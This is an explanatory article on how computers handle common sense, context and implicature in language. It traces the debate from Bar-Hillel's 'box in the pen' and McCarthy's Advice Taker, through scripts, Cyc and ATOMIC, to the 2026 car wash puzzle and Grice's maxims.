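# Common Sense and Context in Computer Language Understanding

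## What words leave out

Computer language understanding is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) that deals with programs that translate, answer questions, follow instructions and hold conversations. One of its oldest problems is that people say less than they mean. Speakers leave out what listeners will supply from the situation, from general knowledge, and from the customs of the people talking. Since 1960, critics have argued that computers lack this ability to fill in what is left out, and many have added that statistical methods neglect it. Four short utterances show the kinds of things a listener may have to add.

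*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) puts the sentence "The box was in the pen" into a very short story about a boy, John, who is looking for his toy box and finds it. English speakers take the pen to be a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. The story never mentions sizes, so readers supply them from what they already know.

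"Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability that "yes" would fully answer, but listeners understand it as a request. Arai and Ren (2026) point out in *DRInQ*, a test of how well AI models interpret questions, that it remains a request indoors or outdoors, so the listener needs to know very little about the setting. English speakers habitually ask for things this way. The University of Edinburgh's course page *Language as action* lists seven indirect ways to ask someone to close a window, including "Did you forget the window?" and "I'm cold."

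The meaning of "Don't you feel cold?" depends largely on the scene. In Arai and Ren's example, a timid house guest says it to the host, who is sitting by an open, draughty window. The guest most likely wants the window closed. Arai and Ren offer four other readings, which are "put on a jacket", "that was cruel", "I could turn on the heater", and the literal question of whether the host is cold. Each would fit some other scene. A parent who says the same words to a child in a T-shirt probably wants the child to put on a jacket. To choose the right reading, the listener has to know who is speaking to whom, where they are, and what a shy person would rather not say outright.

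One puzzle became popular in 2026: "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." Fifty metres is an easy walk, but the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned, so the answer is to drive. The need to bring the car is an *unstated condition*, a requirement that nobody mentions but that the right answer must satisfy. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) also uses a distance of 50 metres, while Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, uses 100 and reports that every major model in the study recommended walking.

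### The terms

*Literal meaning* is what a sentence means by its words and grammar alone. The literal meaning of the salt sentence is a question about ability. *Context* is whatever outside the words helps determine what an utterance means: the situation, the people, their history and their conventions. *You, human* (Farrell, 2024), an article for professional translators, distinguishes context from *co-text*, the words around a word on the page. The toy box is part of the co-text of "pen". The draughty window is part of the context of the guest's question, and would be there even if nobody had written it down.

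*Pragmatics* is the study of how context contributes to what a speaker means. An *implicature* is something a speaker conveys without saying it, as the guest conveys a wish about the window. The survey *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example from a shop. Ann asks Bill, "Do you sell paste?" and Bill answers, "I sell rubber cement." Ann gathers that Bill has no paste, although he doesn't say so.

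A *social convention* is a shared practice that determines how people in a community interpret an utterance. The salt request depends on one. Another convention, in some places, is to refuse an offer of food once out of politeness. A host who doesn't know this custom understands the word "no" but takes the plate away instead of offering again.

*Common ground* is what people in a conversation both know and know they share. "Did you get my email?" is often a nudge to reply, but *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022) observes that between two people repairing an internet connection, it is simply a question about whether the email arrived. They understand it that way because each knows what the other is trying to do.

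*Common sense* is wider than common ground. It is the everyday knowledge and judgement that speakers expect any competent listener, even a stranger, to have, and so leave unstated. Examples include the sizes of pens and the fact that a car wash needs a car.

### Bar-Hillel's argument against machine translation

According to his survey *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), Bar-Hillel was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his working time on machine translation in June 1952. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers. Many of the groups aimed for fully automatic, high-quality translation, meaning output as good as an experienced human translator's with no human editor to correct it. He thought this unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether", and used the example of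 the box in the pen as his proof.

Italian has different words for a writing pen and an enclosure, so anyone translating the story into Italian must first decide which kind of pen John's box was in. Human readers decide without noticing, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do it.

In a 1949 memorandum that helped launch the field, Warren Weaver proposed that a program could work out the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this holds for the intelligent readers authors write for, and that Weaver had assumed without argument that it also holds for machines. More text helps a reader who already has the right knowledge. In John's story, the reader uses the relative sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens, which the author could go on for pages without stating. Neighbouring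 words can also mislead. A program that learns to translate "pen" as French *plume* when "inkstand" is nearby will get "The pen was in the inkstand" right but mistranslate "The inkstand was in the pen".

Bar-Hillel's colleagues always responded first by suggesting that the machine be given the knowledge. He answered that it would then need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical" because the facts a person knows are in a sense infinite. Somebody who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People don't store all these facts; they work them out when they need them. He allowed that a machine might make such inferences, but nobody had a serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would. Macklovitch (1995) later restated the point using the pen example, saying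 that the facts about size are no use without the ability to reason from them.

The last step, which concerns frequency, is the weakest. Bar-Hillel did not know how often such sentences occur, and conceded that a whole scientific article might contain none. He argued that as long as they sometimes occur, anyone who promises human quality will have to employ an editor. But his own standard was the average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes, so a machine that occasionally misreads a word like "pen" could still beat that translator on average.

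Something like this has since happened. At the annual Conference on Machine Translation, annotators grade human translations alongside machine output without assuming that the human ones are better. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) re-examined the detailed error annotations and found that a human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. The organisers chose harder texts in 2025, and *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human translations in the top group for only six of 15 pairs. Depending on the language pair, annotators found at least one error in 19 to 87 per cent of the human-translated segments that *REBEAL* examined, so the machines have beaten ordinary commissioned work, which is roughly the standard Bar-Hillel set. They still have trouble with non-standard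 writing, specialist terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender, but his conclusion has failed as a forecast for many language pairs.

In 2024 Farrell found that OpenAI's GPT-4 translated the "pen" holding John's box as *penna*, a writing pen, while Google Translate and DeepL both chose *recinto*, an enclosure such as a sheep pen. Farrell thinks *recinto* is a fair reading, since John may live on a farm. *Language models imply world models* (2026), a post on the blog The Universe of Discourse, reports that when Anthropic's model Claude was asked in February 2026 what "pen" meant in the sentence, it answered that it was most likely a playpen or animal pen, because a box would not fit inside a writing pen. The post adds that Bar-Hillel's article was presumably in Claude's training data, so this one sentence is now poor evidence of understanding.

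Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) ran a wider, more informative test in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*. They had 57 models pick the sense of a word in context, the step Bar-Hillel had isolated, and the best model was right 95.6 per cent of the time. The models chose from a list of dictionary senses, which makes the task easier. On the hardest items, though, professional lexicographers agreed only moderately with one another.

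Farrell nevertheless maintains that Bar-Hillel is still right, and offers the Italian sentence "Brian di Nazareth è un film del 1979". The film is *Monty Python's Life of Brian*, and GPT-4 repeatedly failed to supply that title. The sentence is hard to translate, but a film's foreign title is a fact that somebody can write down and a machine can learn. The premise of the 1960 argument is stronger than its conclusion, because readers do need knowledge that the passage does not contain. Bar-Hillel misjudged whether a machine could ever acquire that knowledge, or something that does the same job. He came close to seeing how it could when he remarked in the survey that machines unable to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would never translate consistently well.

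### What "statistical" used to mean

The machines of the 1990s and 2000s learned in a modest sense, through *statistical machine learning*, which fits a system to data instead of having people write its rules by hand. For language, the data consisted largely of counts. A *language model*, a system that learns to predict text, could estimate how likely "working" is after "telephone is" by counting how often a large collection of text contains "telephone is working" and dividing by how often it contains "telephone is". A University of Edinburgh article traces useful models of this kind to the mathematician Claude Shannon in 1948, and their spread in translation and speech recognition to the 1970s and 1980s. Translation programs similarly counted blocks of a few words and the ways human translators had rendered them.

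In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, Davis and Marcus (2015) give an example that shows what such counts can and cannot do. In June 2015 they asked Google Translate to put "The electrician is working" and "The telephone is working" into German. German uses different verbs for the two, *arbeitet* for labouring and *funktioniert* for functioning properly, and the program chose correctly both times. This required no knowledge of what an electrician is, because in the texts behind the program the German word for "electrician" often appeared near the word for "labouring", and the word for "telephone" near the word for "functioning properly".

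With longer sentences, the program chose the wrong sense of "working". For "The electrician that came to fix the telephone is working", its output described an electrician who functions properly, and for "The telephone on the desk is working", a telephone that labours. In the first sentence, "telephone" is closer to "working" than "electrician" is. Counting neighbouring words picks the right sense when the relevant word is nearby, but it does not identify who or what is working.

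Bar-Hillel objected to this method before anyone could use it on a large scale. In 1960 he warned that a program that always prints the likeliest rendering might produce smooth text in which perhaps one sentence in twenty is wrong, with nothing to alert the reader. That concern still holds, though the electrician example is now weaker evidence about statistical methods in general. Current language models also learn from text, usually with further training to follow instructions, but they compute a representation of each word that depends on the rest of the passage, including distant parts, rather than counting nearby words.

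### The missing ingredient

The complaint that AI lacks common sense took its modern form while statistical systems were succeeding. Davis and Marcus wrote that language programs succeeded, almost without exception, to the extent that a task required only manipulating words or short phrases. Statistics gave those programs a "distant proxy" for common sense, but Davis and Marcus saw no way to reach human-level understanding without the kind of knowledge people don't need to be told, such as that a polyester shirt can't replace lettuce in a salad. Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, agreed with several earlier authors that common sense was the "missing ingredient" behind AI's silliest mistakes, but complained that hardly anyone had said what it was. Choi (2022), in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, wrote that AI remained "narrow and brittle"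 because it could not reason intuitively about everyday situations, which requires rich background knowledge of the physical and social world.

The criticisms in this literature sound alike, but they describe three different faults, and a system could have one without the others.

The simplest explanation for why machines misunderstand language is that they lack knowledge. In Bar-Hillel's example, "The box was in the pen," a machine has to know the usual sizes of boxes and pens to tell that "pen" means an enclosure. The obvious remedy is to write such knowledge down. Doug Lenat's Cyc project spent decades doing this, recording facts such as that you can't pick something up unless you're near it. Davis and Marcus consider hand-built collections like this one of several useful methods, none of which is sufficient alone.

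A second charge is that machines fail to reason about speakers. A program might contain every fact about draughts, windows and body temperature and still tell the timid guest that the host feels fine. It would lack the step from the words to the guest's reason for choosing them, a step that the philosopher Paul Grice made central to the theory of conversation. Davis and Marcus give a wordless example, the scene in *The Godfather* in which the film producer Jack Woltz wakes to find his horse's severed head in his bed. Woltz has to see that Tom Hagen arranged this to make him realise what Hagen could do to *him*. Davis and Marcus treat this as one more piece of commonsense reasoning, but it differs from the shirt and salad examples because the inference is about what one person intends another to recognise.

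The third charge is that machines do not take part in social life. Brachman and Levesque make part of this argument. They say common sense consists in using what one knows at the right moment, for a purpose, so winning a trivia game about whether a grizzly bear outweighs a wheelbarrow is not common sense. They call Cyc, in a demonstration about *Romeo and Juliet*, "just a fancy calculator" because it has no past or purposes of its own, and only the person at the keyboard has goals. Their remedy is a complete cognitive system with aims and experiences. On the social version of the charge, a machine would also have to belong to a community. The host who offers the food again, on this view, not only knows a rule about refusals but also lives among people who follow the custom and who notice and mind when somebody breaks it.

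A fourth view, opposed to the other three, is that text supplies what is needed. Choi leans towards it. She argued that formal logic had proved too brittle for everyday knowledge, and that since people acquire much of their knowledge through language, machines should too. Her group's system COMET learned from ATOMIC, a collection of 1.3 million everyday facts and rules in ordinary words. COMET could also handle situations that ATOMIC did not cover. Given that Gary stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches, it inferred that he might want to start a fire. In 2022 Choi still thought that ordinary language models fell far short without a collection like ATOMIC to learn from.

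The Universe of Discourse makes a bolder form of the argument that doesn't rely on the textbook. It argues that coherent speech plausibly requires a model of a large part of the world, that Claude speaks coherently, and that Claude therefore probably has such a model. On this account, Bar-Hillel's universal encyclopedia now exists and Claude has absorbed it. The blogger grants that the first premise could be false. Another difficulty, which Bar-Hillel would have recognised, is that people leave things out when they write, too. Hardly anyone has had reason to write that a car must be present to be washed, and Arai and Ren say that the reasoning by which listeners combine social and contextual cues is "rarely articulated in text".

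## The view that everyday knowledge must be written down

People seldom have reason to write that a car must be present to be washed, but somebody could deliberately write it down. That proposal is older than Bar-Hillel's attack on machine translation. McCarthy (1960) presented it in *Programs with Common Sense* at a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958, where Bar-Hillel spoke against it. McCarthy, who had helped found the field of AI in 1956, described a program called the *Advice Taker* that nobody had yet built. It would store its knowledge as sentences in a formal language, and people would improve it by telling it things.

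Programmers instruct a computer mostly with commands in a fixed order, while people instruct one another mostly by stating facts and adding a few words about what they want done. McCarthy listed advantages of stating facts. The listener can combine a new fact with everything it already knew. The order of the facts hardly matters, so it is easy to add afterthoughts. The speaker also needs to know little about the listener's current state.

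McCarthy also argued that for a program to learn something, it "must first be capable of being told it". Arthur Samuel's draughts program of the 1950s improved by adjusting the weight it gave to various features of a position, but no scheme of the time could have discovered an abstract principle of the game. By McCarthy's definition, a program has common sense if it works out, without prompting, enough of what follows directly from what people tell it and what it already knows.

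Later advocates pointed to the failures of systems that lacked written common sense. Lenat, the founder of Cyc, noticed that the expert systems of the 1980s broke down on unusual cases partly because nobody had entered facts as obvious as "if someone dies, they stay dead". Brachman and Levesque make the same complaint about self-driving cars trained on data. The cars make silly mistakes, can't give the driver a reason, and can't take advice, which leaves people with "fragile, inscrutable, incorrigible systems". If a system acts on written facts, its owner can find the fact behind a mistake and change it. The system can also use a fact in situations the person who wrote it never thought of.

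### Getting to the airport

In McCarthy's one worked example, a man is sitting at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. His car is also at home. The Advice Taker has to deduce from general premises that he should walk to the car and drive it to the airport.

Five of the premises are facts about places:

`at(I, desk)`, `at(desk, home)`, `at(car, home)`, `at(home, county)`, `at(airport, county)`

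Another makes `at` transitive, so that if the desk is at home and home is in the county, the desk is in the county. Two more say that home is walkable and the county is drivable. With its variables spelled out, the rule for driving reads:

`drivable(area), at(start, area), at(destination, area), at(car, start), at(I, car) → can(go(start, destination, driving))`

One rule is that I can drive from one place to another if both lie in a drivable area, the car is at the starting place, and I am at the car. The rule for walking is similar but has no condition about a car. Another rule is that once I have gone somewhere, I am there.

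The driving rule requires the man to be at his car, but he is at his desk. The walking rule lets him go from the desk to the car, since both are at home and home is walkable. Two general premises about action then combine these steps into a plan to walk to the car and then drive to the airport. A final premise turns the first step of any plan that leads to a wanted result into a command, so the program concludes `do(go(desk,car,walking))`, which tells the man to walk to his car.

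McCarthy deliberately left out the premise that one can drive from home to the airport, as he explained in his reply to Bar-Hillel. A county with *n* known places has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of places, so a thousand places would require 499,500 separate sentences about driving between them. Nobody remembers all of these, so giving the machine one of them would be cheating. A few rules cover every journey in the county, including those nobody has considered.

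Bar-Hillel said McCarthy's paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He pointed out that calling a taxi might be cheaper, or that the man might cancel his flight. The right decision also depends on the time of the flight, the distance and the speed of the car, none of which appears in the premises. McCarthy answered that he had meant the example as an aid to thinking about reasoning, not as a practical travel planner.

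Bar-Hillel's main objection was harder to answer. A machine with "countless millions of facts" in memory would still have to pick out the dozen or so that bear on getting to the airport. He did not believe that any program could sort all the facts in the universe into those relevant to a given problem and those not.

McCarthy had seen the difficulty. He wrote that the deduction routine is mechanical and must never run on everything the program knows, and that any intelligence will lie in the procedures that choose its premises. He sketched one such procedure, which works like a filing system. The program looks first under "wanting to be at the airport" and finds nothing, then under "wanting to be somewhere", where it finds the rules about walking and driving, and finally under "wanting something", where it finds the general rules about plans. This works as long as somebody has filed each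 fact under the heading where the program will look for it. McCarthy expected that once researchers had solved the conceptual problems in such a small example, they could easily make it more complex. Later systems support Bar-Hillel's view on that point instead.

### Rules with exceptions

The taxi objection also exposed a problem with the logic. In ordinary deduction, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added, but new information can overturn an everyday conclusion. The man can drive to the airport unless the battery is flat, the road is closed or someone has borrowed the keys. Nobody could list every such exception in the driving rule, and a program that had to rule them all out first would never act.

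*Default reasoning* draws conclusions that hold unless something overrides them. In an example from Davis and Marcus, a program's table of categories marks birds as able to fly. Robins inherit this property, but the table cancels it for penguins. A program told only that Pip is a bird concludes that Pip can fly. When told that Pip is a penguin, it withdraws that conclusion, although the earlier information is still true.

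By 2015, when Davis and Marcus surveyed the field, researchers understood several kinds of everyday reasoning well enough to automate them. Programs could reason about categories and their defaults, and about time. For example, a program could infer that Mozart died before Beethoven from the facts that he was born earlier and died younger. Programs could also reason about the direction of change, for instance that fewer foxes mean fewer rabbit deaths in the short run. Planning worked well when there was a single actor, events happened one at a time and the program had all the relevant information.

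Cooking dinner for a partner's parents lies outside those limits. One can describe it as getting to know them, making pasta, or lowering a knife through a courgette, and Davis and Marcus thought the problem of how a program should connect these levels was largely unsolved. A person knows at once that slicing off a finger while cutting the courgette would interfere with getting to know the parents. Davis and Marcus add that researchers had done little work of any kind on social institutions and many aspects of how people understand one another's minds. Much of what speakers leave out concerns those subjects, so the successes of formal reasoning were of limited help with conversation.

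Defaults are also all or nothing, whereas people hold beliefs more or less strongly. Soru (2026), in *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, proposes attaching a probability to every written statement and using the logic to keep the probabilities consistent. If statement *A* implies statement *B*, then *A* cannot be more probable than *B*:

*A* ⊨ *B* ⟹ *P*(*A*) ≤ *P*(*B*)

Suppose a vision program reports a 90 per cent chance that an object is a cup but only a 60 per cent chance that it is a container. Every cup is a container, so at least one figure is wrong, and a correction step can adjust them.

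Soru also updates the old argument that written knowledge can be corrected. In Soru's example, a security camera records someone with a box at the garden gate at 22:04, and a program has to judge whether the person is a courier or a burglar. It combines the police's burglary rate for the area, the carrier's delivery hours and the household's own record of orders. If the household cancels its order, one belief changes, the probability of a burglary changes as a result, and anyone can trace why. A language model has no comparable place to make that single change.

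### Scripts

Roger Schank and Robert Abelson of Yale thought that people understand most daily events by recognising a familiar routine. In a 1977 book, they called the written form of such a routine a *script*. Their best-known example describes a visit to a restaurant.

| Part of the script | What it contains |
| --- | --- |
| Roles | customer, waiter, cook, cashier, owner |
| Props | table, menu, food, bill, money |
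| Starting conditions | the customer is hungry and has money |
| Scenes | entering, ordering, eating, leaving |
| Results | the customer is no longer hungry and has less money; the owner has more |

The roles and props are *slots*, blanks that the program fills in from the story. For example, a story might read, "A man went into a restaurant. He ordered a steak. He paid and left." The first sentence calls up the script and puts the man in the customer slot. The second matches the ordering scene and puts the steak in the food slot. The third matches the leaving scene. Between ordering and leaving, the script has a scene in which the customer eats the food. The story doesn't mention this scene, so the program assumes that it took place as usual, fills in the slots, and concludes that the man ate the steak. This is a default conclusion, and a further sentence saying that he sent the steak back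 untouched would override it.

The program can do this without a general theory of hunger or payment, but it must identify the story as a restaurant visit, which raises the problem of relevance again. *Skimming Stories in Real Time* (DeJong, 1979) describes how an earlier Yale program, SAM, chose its scripts. Each script had a list of events that suggested it, such as "John was hungry" for the restaurant script. SAM kept a shortlist of likely scripts, but when none of them fitted, it had to try all its scripts.

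Single words are an unreliable guide to which script fits a story. DeJong imagines a bank robber who runs into a McDonald's restaurant and holds 25 people hostage for more than four hours. The restaurant script would be useless for that story. Readers recognise a road accident in "The car hit a tree", although "car", "hit" and "tree" each appear in many other sentences. "The ground trembled" means an earthquake, but a mention of fog-covered ground or trembling hands does not.

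DeJong's program, FRUMP, called up a script when it found an event central to that script, such as police apprehending a suspect. A word that named the routine, like "arrest", could also call up the script, and one script could call up another. After a robbery, FRUMP predicted an arrest, which helped it interpret a vague sentence such as "He was caught only minutes later." FRUMP took stories straight from the United Press International news wire, including stories its programmers had never seen, and printed summaries. Many other programs of the period worked only in a small artificial setting, as Terry Winograd's SHRDLU did with its toy blocks.

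FRUMP had 48 scripts, each a short list of events to expect. In the script for an arrest, the police go to the suspect, there may be a fight, and the police apprehend him, take him to a station, charge him, and then lock him up or release him on bond. FRUMP looked in the text for the expected events and skipped the rest.

On 27 March 1979 the wire carried a story about Paula Blatt, a 78-year-old girdle designer in Cleveland. It began by saying that the arrival of pantyhose had "killed her business". FRUMP could not interpret the words between "killed" and "Paula Blatt", chose its script for deaths, and printed the summary "Paula Blatt has been killed."

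DeJong did not think another script would prevent this kind of mistake, because nobody writing scripts would anticipate a story about a girdle designer's comeback. A grammatical analysis would have shown that "business" was the object of "killed", but he had designed FRUMP to interpret text without analysing its grammar first. He hoped that later programs would make more flexible predictions.

Another mistake was easier to repair. In November 1978 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told visiting American senators that his country had once tested a neutron bomb. FRUMP's only script for bombs was about war, so its summary read "Russian bombers have attacked Russia." The programmers added a script and vocabulary for weapons tests, and FRUMP's second summary said that Brezhnev had told the United States that Russia had tested a bomb. The repair shows the appeal of written knowledge, since the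 programmers could see what was missing and add it. But they had to do that work themselves to cover just one more kind of event.

The results of one full day's run suggest how much of this work remained. On 5 April 1979, 368 items came over the wire. DeJong judged that 121 were news stories about routine events, the kind a script could in principle handle. FRUMP had the right script for 29 of them and processed 11 correctly. He wrote that this was a poor day, and that FRUMP usually processed about 10 per cent of all wire items correctly, compared with 3 per cent that day. Its vocabulary of roughly 1,100 words caused more errors than anything else. He thought the only obstacle to adding four or five thousand more words was the effort.

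### Cyc

Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to make that effort for common sense as a whole. Brachman and Levesque call it the longest continuously running project in AI.

Cyc stores knowledge as *assertions* in a logical language. One assertion, `(genls Tree-ThePlant Plant)`, means that every tree is a plant. Any assertion about plants in general, such as that they die eventually, then applies to trees, including any particular tree in a question. Other assertions are rules with conditions, and Cyc can chain many of them to reach a conclusion that nobody entered.

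Cyc's millions of assertions cannot all be true together, since they include pairs such as "Dracula is a vampire" and "there are no vampires". Its engineers dealt with this by dividing the knowledge into local contexts called *microtheories*. The first assertion belongs to a microtheory about the novel, and the second to one about the real world. Each microtheory must be internally consistent, but it may contradict another. A specialised microtheory can also inherit assertions from more general ones, so the engineers don't have to repeat for the novel that people have two legs and that doors open.

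Microtheories also help with relevance, because Cyc can answer a question about Dracula without searching its assertions about tax law. But something still has to determine which microtheory a question belongs to. In a conversation that moves from a film to the price of the tickets, the right microtheory may change from one sentence to the next. By 2019 Cyc also had more than 1,100 specialised reasoning procedures.

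According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of Cyc, four decades of work produced about 30 million assertions and took some 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years. Liu judges the project a failure because the general intelligence that Lenat repeatedly predicted never arrived. Brachman and Levesque, who are less critical, think that a future system could use much of what Cyc contains, but that Cyc lacks an overall design for deciding which knowledge to consult next, when to try again and when to give up. In 2023, shortly before Lenat died, he and Gary Marcus proposed combining a system like Cyc with language models, so that explicit reasoning could make the models' fluent output more trustworthy.

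The failure counts heavily against the hope that common sense would emerge once a collection of written knowledge became large enough, because few collections will ever receive as much human labour as this one. It does not show that written knowledge is useless.

### Volunteers, paid workers and language models

Other researchers tried to collect the knowledge more cheaply. In 1999 a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began asking volunteers on the internet to type in simple facts. ConceptNet, which grew out of that project, links pairs of everyday phrases by labelled relations. For example, a knife is *used for* cutting, and a book is *found at* a library. By 2017, after its makers had added material from dictionaries and other databases, it had more than 21 million links.

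Ordinary phrases are easier to collect than logical statements, but harder to reason with. The entry about the knife doesn't specify whether it holds for every knife, or what happens if the knife is blunt. A program can use ConceptNet to find that knives and cutting are related, but can't prove much from it.

ATOMIC, which Yejin Choi's group released in 2019, concentrated on people and events, an area that the logicians had barely touched. Paid workers read short descriptions of events and wrote down what would probably come before and after. The first version held about 877,000 of these if-then statements, sorted into nine types of relation. The 1.3 million that Choi described in 2022 were in a later version. If X pays Y a compliment, the entries cover why X did it, what X is probably like, how Y feels and what Y will want to do next, perhaps return the compliment. Other researchers later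 collected judgements about social norms in a similar way.

Even a million entries will miss most of the situations that come up in a conversation. Antoine Bosselut and colleagues built COMET to fill the gaps automatically. They took a language model already trained on a large amount of text and trained it further on the entries in ATOMIC or ConceptNet. The model had to produce the second half of an entry from the first half and the type of relation.

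In 2019 human judges accepted 77.5 per cent of COMET's top answers when it was trained on ATOMIC, and 91.7 per cent when it was trained on ConceptNet. These figures are dated, since they describe a small model of that time. The judges also assessed only whether each statement was plausible by itself, and producing a plausible statement is easier than producing the right one when a conversation needs it. Brachman and Levesque made a similar point when they grouped COMET with the older projects. They saw it as another way to enlarge a store of knowledge, one that left open when and how a system should use that knowledge.

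For a while, the written collections still gave a clear advantage. When Choi's group tested OpenAI's GPT-3 with only a few examples to guide it, GPT-3 scored about 12 percentage points below a much smaller model trained on ATOMIC. Then, in work published in 2022, the same group had GPT-3 write the if-then statements and trained a second model to throw out the bad ones. The resulting collection, which could be used to train other models, was larger, more varied and more accurate than the one people had written. This counts against the view that people must write everyday knowledge down, because a model trained on ordinary text could evidently supply much of what the paid workers had written.

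### The car wash answer, from axioms

Language models have failed on the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and written knowledge looks like it could help. Soru derives the right answer from a few axioms, but did not test the argument with an experiment.

The derivation starts from the goal and works backwards, a method called *backward chaining*:

1. The goal is that something washes the car.
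2. One axiom says that whatever does the washing is a car wash.
3. Another says that if one thing washes another, the two share a location. The car must therefore be where the car wash is.
4. At present the car shares a location with its owner, and not with the car wash.
5. Any plan that reaches the goal must move the car, so the owner should drive.

The program never uses the distance. Backward chaining also partly answers Bar-Hillel, because the program looks up only the rules that could produce the goal, then the rules that could satisfy their conditions, and so on. It doesn't look up the library's opening hours or the boiling point of water. Each answer comes with a list of the facts that led to it, as the advocates of written knowledge have always promised.

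The axioms, however, came from somebody who already knew the answer. By the standard McCarthy set in 1958, a premise is fair only if one could expect to find it in the memory of any competent machine, and not if it anticipates the particular problem. The axiom about sharing a location does fairly well by that standard, since it also applies to dishes and dogs. The axiom that whatever washes is a car wash does badly, since it implies that a man who washes his dog is a car wash. Limiting the axiom to cars would not fix it, because people also wash cars at home with a bucket. Limiting it further, to cars whose owners have decided on a commercial wash, would make it apply to little besides the puzzle.

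Defining a shared location is also difficult. The car and the car wash are 100 metres apart, which counts as the same place for many purposes, such as delivering a parcel to the right town. The derivation needs a stricter sense, in which being on the same street doesn't count. People adjust the meaning of such words to the task without noticing, but the axiom has to make the distinction explicit. Bar-Hillel complained in 1958 that McCarthy's `at` blurred being in a place with being near it, and the new axiom must separate the two.

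Soru expects small language models to extract statements from web pages in many languages, along with a probability for each, so that nobody has to write them all by hand. Another program would estimate what no page states by looking at similar cases. For example, if no source gives the proportion of 20-to-22-year-olds who have been to Ibiza, the program could start from the figure for 18-to-20-year-olds. This is a sensible way to estimate a missing number, but it is less clear how the program would produce a missing rule, such as that washing a car requires the washer and the car to be together, if writers hardly ever state it.

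Choosing the right goal matters even more than supplying the axioms. The question "Should I walk or drive?" appears to be about how a person should cover 100 metres. If a program took the goal to be getting the owner to the car wash, it could apply McCarthy's rule for walking and conclude that the owner can walk, since the owner is at home and the car wash is in the same walkable neighbourhood. Every step would be valid, but the car would not get washed. Soru's derivation succeeds because its first line already gives washing the car as the goal. To write that line, someone has to work out from the question what the asker is trying to do.

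## The view that listeners reason about speakers

The car wash question opens with "I want to wash my car." If the asker only wanted to know how to cover 50 metres, they would have no reason to mention this. A listener can therefore assume that the sentence is relevant to the answer and that the asker is making the trip to get the car washed. In doing so, the listener assumes that people have reasons for saying what they say, and Paul Grice based a theory of conversation on that assumption.

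### Grice's derivation

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975), based on Grice's 1967 Harvard lectures, separates what a speaker says from what the speaker implicates. In one example, one person asks how a mutual friend is getting on in a new job at a bank, and another replies that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The second speaker may well have implicated that the friend is the sort of person who might steal, but did not say so.

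According to Grice, listeners can work out such things because they treat conversation as a joint activity. His *cooperative principle* is that speakers should contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He placed four groups of more specific rules, or *maxims*, under this principle.

| Maxim | What it asks of a speaker |
| --- | --- |
| Quantity | Give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more |
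| Quality | Don't say what you believe is false or lack evidence for |
| Relation | Be relevant |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity |

Grice thought people expect the same of any cooperative partner. Someone who is mending a car and needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

In one of his examples, a driver standing beside a stationary car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol. The passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The driver can reason as follows:

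1. The passer-by has said that there is a garage round the corner.
2. Nothing suggests that the passer-by is being uncooperative, so the remark should be relevant to my lack of petrol.
3. It would be relevant only if the passer-by thinks that the garage is, or may be, open and has petrol to sell.
4. The passer-by knows that I can work this out, and has done nothing to stop me thinking it.
5. So the passer-by intends me to think that I may be able to buy petrol there.

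If the passer-by had added "but it's closed today", the driver would have dropped the conclusion. Implicatures are like default conclusions in that further information can cancel them without making the original sentence false.

Speakers can also convey something by openly breaking a maxim. Grice imagines a professor who writes a reference for a philosophy job and says only that the candidate's English is excellent and his attendance has been regular. The professor knows the candidate's work and that the reader wants to hear about it. The reader concludes that the professor thinks the candidate is no good at philosophy and doesn't want to write it down.

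Grice held that a hearer may grasp an implicature at once, without consciously going through these steps, as long as an argument could replace the intuition. He also accepted that an implicature may be indeterminate, since several explanations could make the same remark cooperative. For example, the remark about prison might instead mean that the friend's colleagues are treacherous.

For the third step in the reasoning, the driver needs the maxims and also has to know that garages sell petrol, that they close at certain times, and that petrol will get the car moving. Grice included background knowledge among the things a hearer relies on, but did not explain how the hearer finds the right piece of it. He wrote that the short instruction to be relevant concealed problems he found "exceedingly difficult". Answering the car wash question also requires both reasoning about the asker and knowledge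 of car washes.

### Indirect requests

The philosopher John Searle used similar reasoning to explain how a question can serve as a request. In a 1975 chapter reprinted in *Expression and Meaning* (1979), he describes cases where a speaker means what the sentence says and something more. "I want you to do it" is a statement about the speaker's wishes, but people use it mainly to make a request.

Searle set out four conditions for a request, which *Pragmatics Indirect Speech Acts PHD* (2025), a text from the University of Mosul, applies to "Can you pass the salt?":

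- The hearer is able to pass the salt.
- The speaker wants the hearer to pass it.
- The speaker is talking about something the hearer would do in the future.
- The utterance counts as an attempt to get the hearer to do it.

"Can you pass the salt?" asks about one condition of a request, that the hearer is able to carry it out, and "I want you to pass the salt" states another, that the speaker wants it done. At a dinner table the hearer's ability is seldom in doubt, so the question would be pointless if it were only about ability. The hearer looks for another purpose, notices that ability is a condition of a request, and passes the salt. This explains why a question about the hearer's ability works as a request when a question about where the salt was mined would not. "I'm cold", used as a request to close a window, is harder because it doesn't mention the hearer or the window, and the hearer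 has to work out what the speaker wants done.

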